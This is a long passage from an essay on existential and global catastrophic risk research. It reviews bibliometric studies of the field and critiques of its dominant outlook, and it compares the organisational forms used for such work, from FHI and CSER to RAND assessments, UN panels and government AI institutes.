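| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Engineered organisms, horizon scans |

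The number of documents published each year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Foundations and governance made up much of the early work, and the food cluster began only in 2015. Around a quarter of each year's publications are about AI, the topic the largest donors prefer. Output dipped in 2020 despite a rise in work on pandemics, and Jehn and colleagues suspect that researchers put their other projects aside.

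Jehn and colleagues conclude that the field is now firmly established. Its growth supports this, but the links between its clusters are weaker evidence. Every pair of clusters shares some references, though sometimes very few. The strongest overlaps connect the foundations cluster to AI and to climate change, while most of the smaller clusters overlap more with some other cluster than with the foundations. The clusters look like neighbouring literatures with a common vocabulary.

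Coupling also measures only what people read, and a field involves more than shared reading. A critic and a defender of Bostrom may cite the same works, while a climate modeller and an economist who study the same famine may have no references in common. Some works are also oddly sorted, such as Ord's *The Precipice*, a general book about existential risk that was placed in the food cluster.

### What a search for two phrases misses

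The famine study by Xia's group is missing from the collection, although few papers are more informative about how a catastrophe could kill billions of people. Its subject, nuclear winter, had its own researchers and terms long before Bostrom's paper. The search also missed a study by Jehn of seaweed as a food after nuclear war, because the study used neither search phrase. Jehn and colleagues list other omissions, including research on harvests failing in several major grain regions at once and much of the work on the collapse of past societies.

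Technical research on AI safety is another large gap. People often publish it on specialist web forums, and an earlier attempt to gather AI research from many sources found only a small fraction in ordinary academic outlets. Search results also depend on the database as well as the search terms. Sundaram and Mani searched Scopus, a commercial database, and found only 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk".

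These omissions affect the review's most striking finding, that nuclear war has no cluster of its own. Other work does cover the subject. In a study that Jehn and colleagues cite, nuclear war accounted for 69 per cent of the mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations' digital library. So the gap mostly reflects a lack of contact between researchers who study nuclear war and those who study catastrophic risk. A similar lack of contact may explain why the review finds ecosystem collapse surprisingly under-researched as a catastrophic risk, since ecologists have studied it for decades.

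A centre that has had no contact with existing research can read it and hire someone who knows it, but it has to pay for research that nobody has done. A search for two phrases cannot distinguish between these cases, so a director would need to ask an ecologist whether the research exists before starting a programme on ecosystem collapse.

### Who writes the papers and where they appear

Authors in the United States and Britain account for about 60 per cent of the publications. Sundaram and Mani got a similar figure from Scopus, 64.8 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for southern and south-eastern Asia, 3.4 per cent for South America and 1.1 per cent for Africa. They searched only literature in English, which must have lowered some of these shares. They also write that no institution in Asia or Africa focuses explicitly on these risks, although their appendix lists centres at Kyoto and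 Peking universities.

About 75 per cent of the authors are men, judging by their first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. In the food cluster, about 85 per cent are men. Only the pandemics and biotechnology clusters have nearly equal numbers of men and women. Jehn and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the subject's origins in technical fields and philosophy, and partly to barriers that women face throughout science.

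A few people write much of the work in some areas. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and David Denkenberger, who works on resilient foods, have published the most documents. Most of the other prolific authors also work on food, where a small group writes most of the papers.

No journal covers the whole subject. *Futures* and *AI & Society* publish the most papers in the collection, but *Futures* mainly covers the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* covers the clusters on AI and on reasoning. A researcher who read both would still miss most of the work on food, pandemics and climate. The regular conferences are almost all in Britain and the United States, which makes it harder for people elsewhere to take part.

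### The argument that one outlook dominates

The best-known attack on the field came from inside its two main university centres. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, then at CSER, argued that a single outlook had shaped the study of existential risk and made it less scientific and more dangerous.

The outlook called the "techno-utopian approach" combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists value the development of people into something beyond present-day humanity. Total utilitarians aim for the largest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermists believe that in some situations the best choice is the one with the best effects on the far future. Someone who holds all three views may conclude that a vast, technologically advanced future is worth so much that protecting it outweighs almost everything else.

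As evidence that this outlook dominates, Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 supplied the standard definitions, and that nearly all the popular books share much of their vision. By May 2021 those two papers had 1,046 citations between them, while the 2018 paper by Liu and colleagues on exposure and vulnerability had 24, a ratio of about 44 to 1. But Bostrom's papers had been out much longer, and the ratio per paper per year is about 5 to 1.

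Cremer reports in the post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) that some reviewers denied that the approach existed or was dominant. Cremer and Kemp describe it as an "ideal type", which a writer can fit without holding every part of it, so their claim is hard to disprove. Beard and Torres divide the history into three successive paradigms: a transhumanist and techno-utopian one, a longtermist one with close ties to effective altruism, and one that grew out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. The ten clusters fit this account better. Bostrom and Ord wrote the most prominent works, but much of the research on food or pandemics would make sense to someone who had never heard of transhumanism.

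One objection to the field is that few people share its values. In a survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. On Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to find this strange. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but think it too risky to rely on one when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

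The obvious reply is that a person can reject all three beliefs and still care a great deal about extinction. Suppose eight billion ordinary people are alive at any time for the next 10,000 years, each living 80 years. That makes a trillion future lives. Someone who values each at only a hundredth of a present life would still give them the combined weight of ten billion present lives, more than everyone now alive.

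Cremer and Kemp largely agree that many moral views condemn extinction. The differences between those views matter more when the numbers of people get larger and the probabilities smaller. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in ten million would then save a billion lives in expectation, so a strict total utilitarian might prefer it to saving 900 million people today. Few others would, especially since nobody can measure such a small change in the risk.

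Cremer and Kemp argue that the field's definitions hide value judgements. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and he proposes making humanity safe before holding a "Long Reflection" about what that potential is. They object that nobody can identify every threat to a thing before deciding what it is. They also ask how much potential must be lost, how permanently and with what probability before something counts as an existential risk.

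Cremer and Kemp's answer to the first problem is fairly good. Extinction would remove nearly every future that anybody wants, so researchers can work on preventing it without agreeing on the rest. They propose separating the study of how catastrophes and extinction could happen from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society. A climate scientist could then estimate the cooling after a nuclear war without taking a position on posthumans.

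One criticism of the approach is that its account of risk is too simple. Researchers who use it tend to list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp give the example of cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere. The particles might seem fairly safe alone, but if a nuclear war stopped people from replacing them, the warming they had masked would return quickly. A list that treated nuclear war and artificial cooling separately would miss this combined risk.

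They add that the approach assumes new technology is nearly unstoppable, and so favours speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, a strategy called differential technological development. They see no good reason to think this would be easier than a ban. They cite weather modification as a counterexample to the assumption, since the United States used it in the Vietnam War and a 1976 treaty seems to have curbed it.

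A commenter on Cremer's post complained that the paper had ignored the case for differential development. Part of that case is that one government or donor can pay for a better vaccine without anyone else's consent, whereas a ban may fail if one powerful country refuses to join. Cremer replied that the paper's point was the lack of peer-reviewed evidence for the strategy, and that it did not aim to settle the matter. The charge that the field rarely considers stopping a technology is now out of date for AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and such proposals are now common.

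One criticism is that the work could justify dangerous measures, because almost any precaution can seem worthwhile if almost infinite value is at stake. Cremer and Kemp cite Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might by default devastate civilisation. Bostrom discusses a system in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers watch for attempts to build a devastating weapon. Cremer and Kemp fear that such ideas would help aspiring autocrats. They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

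Bostrom's defenders can say that this was a thought experiment about what would be necessary if such an invention appeared. Cremer and Kemp reply that Bostrom published it in a policy journal, included a box of policy implications, and promoted it in a widely viewed talk. Both points are fair, but Cremer and Kemp's examples of real abuse come from the response to terrorism and from nuclear weapons. They name no government that has taken emergency powers on the advice of existential risk researchers.

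Cremer and Kemp conclude from these premises that the field needs a wider range of researchers, and that assemblies of ordinary citizens should deliberate on its policy proposals. They also expect varied groups to make fewer mistakes. As with expert panels, this is likely only if the members know something about the question. The commenter who raised differential development also objected that the paper does not mention how hard it is to include future generations in a democracy. Citizens' assemblies would presumably protect future generations only as far as living people care about them. The climate assemblies that Cremer and Kemp cite did recommend far-reaching measures, which is mildly encouraging.

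The strongest premises concern definitions and simple lists of hazards, and a centre could act on both without adopting anyone's politics. The claim about dominance was more accurate for the famous books than for the research as a whole, and it is probably less accurate now.

How colleagues received the paper is evidence too. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom the authors chose because they expected them to be sceptical. According to Cremer, some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared that it would offend donors. Will MacAskill and a commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy replied in public that they welcomed such criticism. No retaliation is on record, but in a field with so few donors, the fear alone could keep people from publishing. The field did eventually absorb the criticism. CSER's 2024 anthology reprints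 Cremer and Kemp as its second chapter, and Kemp is one of the authors of the 2025 review. (OpenAlex showed no link between their paper and the main group of documents, though it cites much of the same literature. The catalogue had probably lost its list of references.)

### Seven questions and a plea for pluralism

In 2022 three researchers with ties to CSER set out the issues more neutrally. Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022), in *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, asked:

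1. How can researchers choose which risks to prioritise?
2. Why should extreme risks from technology come before other global problems, and what harm might the field itself do?
3. What are the possible ways of studying and managing these risks?
4. How can the field take a coherent scientific approach?
5. How should it try to have an impact?
6. How diverse is it, and how would more diversity help?
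7. How should its members reflect on these questions, and communicate about them, as the field grows?

They discuss why people might answer these questions differently, but do not offer definitive answers. A young crop scientist inherits answers to most such questions from crop science, including which methods are respectable and whether researchers are expected to lobby governments. Someone who joins a catastrophic risk centre has to work out their own answers or adopt the director's. Answering one question can also make another harder to answer, because the more approaches a field welcomes, the harder it is to say what its coherent scientific approach is.

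A year later, the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023) argued for having many methods and moral views in one community. Eighteen researchers wrote it after attending a workshop that FHI and CSER held in May 2023, among them Sandberg from FHI, Beard from CSER and Jehn from ALLFED. They gave four reasons. The evidence is so thin that betting on a single approach would be unwise. Disagreement can lead people to ideas they would not have had alone. Reducing the risks takes political coalitions, which are easier to build from a broad base. And nobody can be certain which ethical theory is right.

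The signatories want more work from political science, anthropology, archaeology and other neglected disciplines. They also want more people to share the power to support research, which a few funders now hold. They admit that these changes would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder to agree quickly on the field's priorities.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum found the statement too vague. One asked for a list of the approaches that deserve another look and those that do not. Another suspected that "diversity" really meant more left-wing environmentalism, which Futerman strongly disputed. The most useful comment came from someone familiar with CSER's internal discussions, who said that many of the centre's staff reject or do not care about the unorthodox views outsiders associate with it. According to this commenter, the people who hold those views are louder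 and can crowd out quieter dissenters.

A centre that simply invites everybody will hear most from its most confident members. Anonymous first estimates, like those used in the IDEA protocol, would probably help quieter members more than another statement of principle would. Pluralism also needs a way to drop approaches that keep failing, which Futerman and colleagues do not provide. Forecasts that researchers can check within a year or two would help identify these approaches, where the subject allows such forecasts.

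The two sides agreed on quite a lot. In March 2024, CSER (2024) published a statement of shared principles, whose 27 signatories included Ord and Kemp. It says that eminent academics once predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions, and that the resulting campaigns badly harmed people whom others judged unfit to have children. It calls for openness about evidence and says that everyone must have a say in how society responds to a threat. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp had asked for. The statement does not address the harder questions of how to define existential risk and which risks should come first.

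### The case for a shared framework

Researchers who use different definitions cannot easily combine their results. If one team sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 10 million deaths and another at two billion, their probabilities are for different events. Sundaram and Mani warn that inconsistent terms can also make it harder for governments to coordinate their response. Comparing hazards requires a common measure of harm as well.

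Common terms can also help a small group of researchers find one another. Jehn and colleagues recommend "global catastrophic risk" as the name for the whole subject, because it rarely means anything else. They also favour narrower terms, such as "global catastrophic food failure", which means a worldwide food shortfall of at least 5 per cent that lasts for years. A threshold like this gives agronomists and economists a definite event to model.

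Most papers in the food cluster build on two from 2015, one comparing the cost-effectiveness of resilient foods and one mapping ways to make the food system more robust. This tight framework helped the group study sugar from wood, protein from microbes, edible leaves, trade and island refuges within ten years, all as answers to the same problem. But because the cluster has so few authors, a mistaken assumption in the early papers could spread through all of it before an outsider noticed.

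The framework need not include a moral theory. Researchers can agree on how to report deaths, uncertainty and the failure of critical systems, and leave readers to decide how much the far future matters. Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, try to bring together research on the systemic sources of risk and research on worst-case outcomes. Kemp and Sandberg both co-wrote the paper, so people with quite different views of the field can evidently share such a framework.

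Values would still affect which questions get studied. A team that cares mainly about extinction will study who might survive a nuclear winter, while one that cares mainly about the next billion deaths will study grain stores. If both report their results in the same terms, each can at least use the other's work.

### A new journal or the old ones

Jehn and colleagues suggest that a new journal, free to both authors and readers, might bring the scattered work together. It could take papers that other journals have little reason to publish, such as a comparison of nuclear war with engineered pandemics. It might also attract work that some researchers would otherwise post only on a forum, where few people outside their own circle would find it.

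But they also wonder whether the field is too small for a new journal. It produces about 150 documents a year. If a fifth of them went to the journal, the editors would receive about 30, or three for each of the ten clusters. The editors would need competent referees for AI, crops, volcanoes and moral philosophy, and would probably find many of them among the same few authors. If most of those people also depended on the same donors, the journal would do little to calm the fears that Cremer described.

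Established journals have better referees for most of this work. A climate journal can find someone who knows why too much soot makes a model unstable, and that person probably has no stake in the future of existential risk studies. Papers there also count for more when a postdoc applies to an ordinary department, and they reach scientists who might otherwise never think about catastrophes. Some of the field's most useful work has appeared in such journals. The paper on small volcanoes near vital trade routes appeared in *Nature Communications*, and *Extinction of the human species* appeared in *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, which also covers the loss of other species. Jehn and colleagues published their review in *Earth System Dynamics*.

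Referees from single disciplines may judge an interdisciplinary paper piece by piece, as research councils' reviewers do. This matters more when a result is harder to split into parts. Papers spread across twenty journals are also hard to find, although a living bibliography such as TERRA can gather them at much lower cost than a new journal.

For now, it makes sense to publish each part of the work in a discipline that can check it, and to use occasional special issues for work that compares or joins the parts. *Futures* came close to this in 2018, when one volume included both the classification by Avin's group and Liu's paper, two of the main alternatives to a simple list of hazards. The case for a dedicated journal will be much stronger if editors start receiving more good papers of this sort than they can print.

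## The organisational forms that have been tried

Researchers' employers largely decide how long they can keep writing these papers. Oxford University employed FHI's researchers, who covered almost every hazard in the field. The university hired slowly even before its philosophy faculty stopped FHI recruiting. Other organisations differ in who employs the staff, who can stop the work, how fast they can hire and how many hazards they study, and none of them seems to do well on all four.

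### CSER inside a larger institute

CSER is the surviving centre most similar to FHI. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, counts it among a handful of centres that study several existential risks, and notes that focusing on one is more common.

Cambridge employs CSER's staff, much as Oxford employed FHI's. But CSER shares the Institute for Technology and Humanity (ITH) with two centres that work on AI, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ITH belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities. The University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026), a job advertisement for CSER, lists the School's ten other members, which include the faculties of Classics, Divinity, Music and Philosophy, so on paper the School suits a volcanologist no better than Oxford's philosophy faculty did.

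The important difference is that ITH sits in between and has its own manager, who runs recruitment, budgets, grants and safety rules for the whole institute and reports to the School's deputy secretary. According to the University of Cambridge's *Institute Manager* (2026), ITH spends about £6 million a year. The School's budget is a little over £45 million, so ITH may account for roughly an eighth of it. An office like this exists to deal with short contracts and research grants, which Oxford's philosophy faculty had to handle on top of its normal work. The manager's post is also permanent, unlike the research posts that CSER advertised the same summer.

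The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is less than half the size that the Future of Humanity Institute reached. At the start of 2025 it listed 18 people as full-time staff, but five were administrators, including the manager of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, and only about ten were researchers. It has recruited since then and is probably still about the same size.

The same list names 29 former members of staff, 20 of whom were still research affiliates. Some affiliates come back. The Institute for Technology and Humanity announced the arrival of two assistant professors in global risk and resilience, Alexandru Marcoci, a former senior research associate on that list, and the epidemiologist Charlotte Hammer. Both had been affiliates, as had the current director. Keeping in touch with affiliates costs very little and gives CSER a pool of candidates who already know how to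 work with other disciplines. This presumably makes up for some of what the centre loses through short contracts.

The directorship has been less secure than CSER's standing would suggest. The Future of Life Institute's grant summary, *University of Cambridge*, says its support enabled CSER to fund a full five-year post. Matthew Connelly, a historian from Columbia University, took up the post in July 2023 but left after about 18 months to become a vice dean at Columbia. CSER's advertisement for a successor, *Director (Fixed term)*, offered an initial term of one year. The post might become permanent if CSER's new master's course succeeded, and the director's duties included securing "longevity for the Centre within the University".

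S. M. Amadae, a political scientist, became director in March 2025 and still held the post in August 2026. She came from the University of Helsinki, where she had tenure (Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*). People with a permanent job elsewhere can take a one-year contract, especially as a secondment, which CSER allowed, but few others at that level would risk it.

CSER is now trying to become permanent by teaching, as departments do. Feder reports that the first master's class had about 30 students from 14 countries, who graduated in July 2026 and are moving into jobs in finance, the civil service, think tanks and elsewhere. A course needs lecturers every year, which gives the university a reason to keep some posts when a grant ends. However, ITH advertised another assistant professorship for the centre in December 2025, again for a fixed term.

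The software entrepreneur Carl Feinberg has given several million dollars to endow a professorship of global risk at CSER, which Martin Rees calls a step towards making the centre permanent (University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*). Returns on the endowment pay for the chair, so it does not depend on a funder's next decision. But one professor and a master's course are not a research team, and most of the research still depends on grants.

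One of two posts that CSER advertised in 2026 runs until July 2029 "due to limited funding". It is on a programme that helps policymakers, especially in local government, to use academic evidence. Candidates had to be enthusiastic about reducing global catastrophic risk, while expertise in risk or resilience was desirable but not required. The work is probably useful, though not closely related to human extinction, and it resembles the restricted projects that FHI took on in its early years.

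The other post is closer to CSER's main subject. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) invites people with a doctorate in economics, climate science, engineering, anthropology or another technical field to study environmental catastrophes. The crop scientist from the famine project could apply. The university advertised the job in mid-June but did not plan to interview until the beginning of September. If she started in November, she would have less than two years, because the funding ends in September 2028.

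CSER's survival is only limited evidence that its structure worked. The centre never grew as FHI did, so it never put the same strain on its host university, and it had employed postdocs for eight years before ITH existed. Its founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had also repaired FHI's relations with the head of administration at Oxford's philosophy faculty. Good relations with the university may have mattered as much as the structure.

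Ó hÉigeartaigh now works at the Leverhulme Centre, another part of ITH. A larger institute can keep someone whose interests have moved towards AI, whom a free-standing centre would lose. But two of ITH's three centres already study AI. If donors' interests lead the institute to focus more on AI, few people there may defend CSER's work on volcanoes and food.

For now, CSER still works on a wide range of topics. Feder describes a research project on bond indexes, which helps big investors see where their money goes, and role-playing exercises with military leaders. Amadae found it "eye-opening" how easily the leaders agreed to buy more types of weapons. In 2026 the centre also launched a free online textbook and course on nuclear weapons (University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*).

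### Chicago, Stanford and Heidelberg

The physicist Daniel Holz founded the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), which runs a ten-week summer fellowship, teaches an undergraduate class called "Are we doomed?" and organises conferences. More than 100 students have taken part in the fellowship since 2022, working on subjects from the climate after a nuclear war to deception by AI agents.

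So far XLab is better at introducing students to the field than at employing researchers. The Future of Life Institute gave XLab $380,000 in 2023 and, in *The University of Chicago* (2023), described the long-term aim as a minor (a secondary subject in an American degree) taught by a body with active faculty research groups. Three years later, Holz still speaks of a degree programme as something for the future. When XLab advertised for someone to lead its nuclear programme, it called itself a "small, grant-funded team" and said the job would last as long as the funding did.

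XLab's supporters have found a way around slow university administration. Of the $380,800 that Open Philanthropy recommended for XLab in 2025, $244,728 went to the university (Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025)). The rest went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that hires people and buys things on behalf of university research groups. This arrangement might have let FHI hire the software engineers it wanted during the pandemic, but it would not have helped once the faculty had decided to end the institute's contracts.

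Holz's "ultimate goal is to create a new discipline" for existential threats. That would solve the problem of finding a next job, since graduates could apply to departments in their own subject. But creating the discipline would take decades, and the new departments would still need physicists and agronomists to check their work.

It is less clear whether the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative is active. Stephen Luby, a public-health physician who co-founded it, is helping to design a bioreactor that turns waste methane into protein for fish farming. He hopes it could help to feed people in a food shortage, but his work on it does not necessarily mean that the initiative is active.

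Heidelberg University opened its Centre for Apocalyptic and Post-Apocalyptic Studies in 2021. The centre studies the end of the world largely through the humanities, including history, literature and religion. The German federal government supports centres of this type for a limited number of years, mainly so that they can invite visiting fellows. It is uncertain whether the Heidelberg centre is still taking new fellows in late 2026.

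### Independent institutes

GCRI and ALLFED have no host university that can freeze their hiring. They can appoint anyone they can pay, with or without a doctorate, as soon as they find the right person, and their papers don't need a faculty's approval. Their donors have the final say, because an independent charity has no teaching income and usually no endowment.

GCRI tries to cover all the major hazards with a handful of people, so it cannot employ a specialist in each. It partly makes up for this through its connections. Its founder, Seth Baum, is a research affiliate of CSER and a member of its advisory board.

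ALLFED found a neater solution by specialising in one consequence of catastrophes, the loss of harvests. Because several hazards would ruin harvests in much the same way, a team of engineers and food scientists can prepare for all of them without being expert in each. The staff have enough in common to check one another's calculations. They have less to say about how to prevent a war or a pandemic, and catastrophes that don't damage harvests are mostly outside their expertise.

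An independent institute can be very vulnerable to a loss of funding. In April 2025 ALLFED made an emergency appeal for $800,000 and warned that it would otherwise have to cut half its programmes, even though it had already produced much of the literature on feeding people after a nuclear war. A university department that lost a grant of that size would normally keep its permanent staff and carry on teaching.

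Independent institutes can cover somewhat more disciplines by writing papers with people elsewhere. The 2025 literature review by Jehn and colleagues had nine authors with eight affiliations between them, including ALLFED, CSER and a Dutch institute for radio astronomy. This works for a review that people can divide up and discuss online. Such a group is harder to keep together for years if no single institution employs more than two or three of its members.

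### The team that left Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI began as a team at FHI, set up by the political scientist Allan Dafoe. It left Oxford in 2021 to get away from the philosophy faculty's restrictions, and Sandberg writes that it has since had "great success" as an independent organisation.

Sandberg is hardly neutral about the faculty, but the timing suggests that the team was right to leave. It left about a year after the freeze began, while it still had people, a reputation and a research programme to take with it. Those who stayed at FHI could rarely replace a colleague who left, and the institute closed three years later.

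A spin-out is probably a good choice for a team with one clear subject that donors like, such as AI governance in 2021. A team of the same size working on volcanoes might have run out of money within two years of leaving Oxford. An independent organisation also still has to compete for staff. Dafoe went to DeepMind, Google's AI company, at about the time the team left.

A group's departure also harms the parent institute. FHI lost its largest group when it could not hire a replacement, and the biologists and philosophers who remained lost colleagues they had been able to talk to over lunch. The researchers dispersed further when FHI closed. Bostrom now has an organisation called the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and Sandberg is at the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden. Sandberg counts the new organisations among FHI's successes, but concedes that many are not like FHI or have different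 goals. Most of the researchers found somewhere to continue their work, but their daily arguments with people from other fields were harder to re-create.

### A programme with almost no staff

Some of these people still meet in Oxford's physics department, where FHI had once hoped to move. In February 2026 the department started a series of small discussions. The University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* describes the series as a broad interdisciplinary programme on where AI is going. The physicist Shivaji Sondhi directs it, Sandberg leads the research, and Bostrom and Toby Ord are affiliates.

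The programme scheduled 14 discussions between February and October. The speakers included the physicist David Deutsch on the limits of language models, the economist Roger Myerson on the political economy of AI, and the former Taiwanese minister Audrey Tang on AI for citizens. Other meetings covered secure elections, data centres in orbit and the use of AI to design organisms. The organisers publish summaries of discussions and offer to brief decision-makers.

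Only two people are listed as the seminar's "key personnel", so the department has little to administer. Nobody needs a visa for a three-year post, and the organisers can change the subject as quickly as they can find a speaker. A faculty that would never take on forty researchers might be willing to host a seminar. If the faculty lost interest, the seminar could end without anyone losing a full-time job, but also without much resistance.

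The programme is weak at following up on its meetings. A group might spend an evening on AI and biological weapons and agree that somebody should estimate how much a particular safeguard would reduce the risk, but then everyone goes back to another job. At FHI a postdoc could have started on the estimate the next morning. FHI's whiteboard conversations were useful partly because the same people were there the following week, so 14 meetings with a changing list of guests are a weak substitute. The programme brings many disciplines together, but it covers far fewer hazards than FHI did because all its meetings are about AI or closely related technology.

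### Reports that a government orders

Governments can also buy an assessment from an organisation that already has the staff. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the US Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to report on catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The department gave the work to a research centre run for it by RAND, an American non-profit. RAND's assessment, published in 2024, covers asteroids, super-eruptions, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI.

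This form avoids the hiring problem almost entirely. RAND employs economists, engineers, physicists and political scientists on ordinary contracts and can move them onto a project for a year and then onto something else, so none of them has to commit a career to catastrophic risk. The assessment also compares several hazards in one document for the department responsible for emergencies. FHI wanted to make such comparisons from the start, but could do so only from outside government.

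But the client controls the questions, and the work stops when the client has its report. The Act requires a new assessment only every ten years. That may be often enough for asteroids, but a 2024 chapter on AI was out of date well before the end of 2026. If the department waits until the 2030s, many of the RAND staff who learned to compare these hazards will have moved on, and a new team will have to learn how.

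Sandberg warns that a permanent organisation can lose its mission and keep using resources that others could use better. A temporary, commissioned team cannot do this because it breaks up on schedule, but it does so even if the team was good.

### International panels

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model for assessing a global problem across disciplines. The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set it up in 1988. It does no research of its own. Governments and other bodies nominate scientists, who review the published literature while keeping their jobs at universities and institutes. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line.

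IPCC authors keep their place in their own disciplines. A crop scientist who spends three years on an IPCC chapter still has a job in crop science at the end, and colleagues who recognise the work. Governments also find it hard to dismiss a summary that their own delegates have approved. A catastrophic risk centre can offer neither a place in an established discipline nor a summary approved by governments.

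A panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works too slowly to respond to a new virus. The IPCC's sixth round of reports took from 2015 to 2023. For the volume on physical science alone, 234 authors dealt with about 78,000 review comments, or about 333 each.

Consensus can also weaken an assessment's coverage of catastrophic outcomes. Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that the IPCC had given too little attention to extreme warming and its worst consequences. This is understandable, since statements that every delegate and most authors can accept tend to be about likelier outcomes, for which there is more evidence. Studying the worst 5 per cent of cases may require a smaller group whose members don't have to agree.

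The United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is a smaller version of the same idea. The General Assembly voted to create it in December 2024, and its 21 members are due to report in 2027. They have to study the effects from the first days to decades later, including those on climate, health, farming and economies. The panel therefore needs most of the disciplines that a general centre would need, even though it covers only one hazard.

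Britain, France and Russia voted against setting up the panel but could not stop it, which is an advantage of an international body. However, the panel may need information that only nuclear states have, such as realistic details about targets or data from weapons laboratories. Its mandate also does not allow it to compare nuclear war with other risks. Its members might conclude that governments should store more food, but they could not examine whether the same stores would help after an eruption.

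### Institutes for one hazard

Government institutes for a single hazard can have far more money and authority than any centre described so far. The British government created what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, inside its department for science and technology. The institute tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. AI companies are much more likely to show an unreleased model to a government than to a small university centre. The institute has also advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 a year, about three times the £46,049 at the top of the scale for CSER's research associates.

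Ministers can change a government institute's research agenda more quickly than a philosophy faculty could have changed FHI's. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute and said that it would concentrate on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. A few months later the American government renamed its counterpart and gave it a mission that put more weight on standards and innovation. Neither institute closed, and the British change may have made the institute's work more focused.

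Specialisation also has advantages for the research. If CSER's ten or so researchers divided themselves evenly among six hazards, each hazard would get fewer than two people, and the volcano expert would have no colleague there who could spot a mistake in a paper on volcanoes. A specialist institute is plainly better for tracking asteroids or testing a language model, because it can have fifty people who understand one another's methods and can recruit from one labour market instead of six.

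One thing lost when institutes focus on a single hazard is the study of how hazards combine. Holz says that people who worry about AI are generally worried about "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command, infrastructure or disinformation. An AI institute can hire people who understand computer networks and biology, and the British one has, so a single-hazard institute need not be narrow. But it will find it harder to justify work that starts from another hazard, such as research on how a famine would affect the safety of nuclear weapons.

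Comparing risks is harder still when each hazard has its own organisation. An AI institute, a pandemic agency and an asteroid office can each make a good case for another million pounds, but none has any reason to say that one of the others should get it. They are also unlikely to argue for emergency food, which might help after several disasters but is not specific to one hazard. A finance ministry would have to choose among the three without a common measure of risk.

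The least visible loss is the ability to notice a new subject. Sandberg describes FHI's usual approach as finding an overlooked topic, showing that research on it could make progress, attracting people to it and then moving on. AI safety developed this way. In 2009 no government would have created an AI security institute, and few computer scientists would have joined one. A specialist body cannot easily do the same for the next hazard, because that hazard falls outside its remit. Horizon scans may partly make up for this, but somebody still has to spend three years working on an odd item from the list before anyone else thinks it worthwhile.

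A general centre will waste some effort on topics that come to nothing. That is a fair argument against having many such centres, but there are now so few that this seems unlikely to become a problem.

One FHI member quoted by Sandberg thought the structure was never the "secret sauce" and that success came from rare people and an unusual intellectual culture. Anyone who copied the organisation chart without the people would probably be disappointed. But FHI had both the people and the culture in 2019, and within five years it had lost them because of its place in the university.

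| Form | Who can stop the work | Strengths | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre under one faculty (FHI) | The faculty or university | Many hazards; people who talk every day | Slow hiring, then a freeze and closure |
| Centre in a larger institute (CSER) | The university; funders, post by post | An office used to such centres; posts linked to teaching | Short contracts; a one-year directorship; slow hiring |
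| Student-centred laboratory (XLab) | The university; a few donors | Brings many students into the field cheaply | Small grant-funded team; degree still only planned |
| Independent institute (GCRI, ALLFED) | Donors | Free choice of staff; fast hiring | Little protection when money runs short, as at ALLFED in 2025 |
| Spin-out (Centre for the Governance of AI) | Its board and donors | Escapes the host's rules with its team intact | The parent loses the team; unproven for topics donors neglect |
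| Discussion programme (Oxford Physics) | The department or the organisers | Very little to administer; quick to change subject | No research team to follow up ideas; mostly AI |
| Commissioned assessment (RAND) | The government client | Staff already in place; compares hazards | Ends on delivery; the AI chapter aged within two years |
| International panel (IPCC, UN nuclear panel) | Member governments | Authority; authors keep their own careers | Slow; the IPCC's critics say it neglects extreme outcomes |
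| Government institute for one hazard (AI Security Institute) | Ministers | High pay; access to company models; depth | Politics can change the remit; no comparison between hazards |
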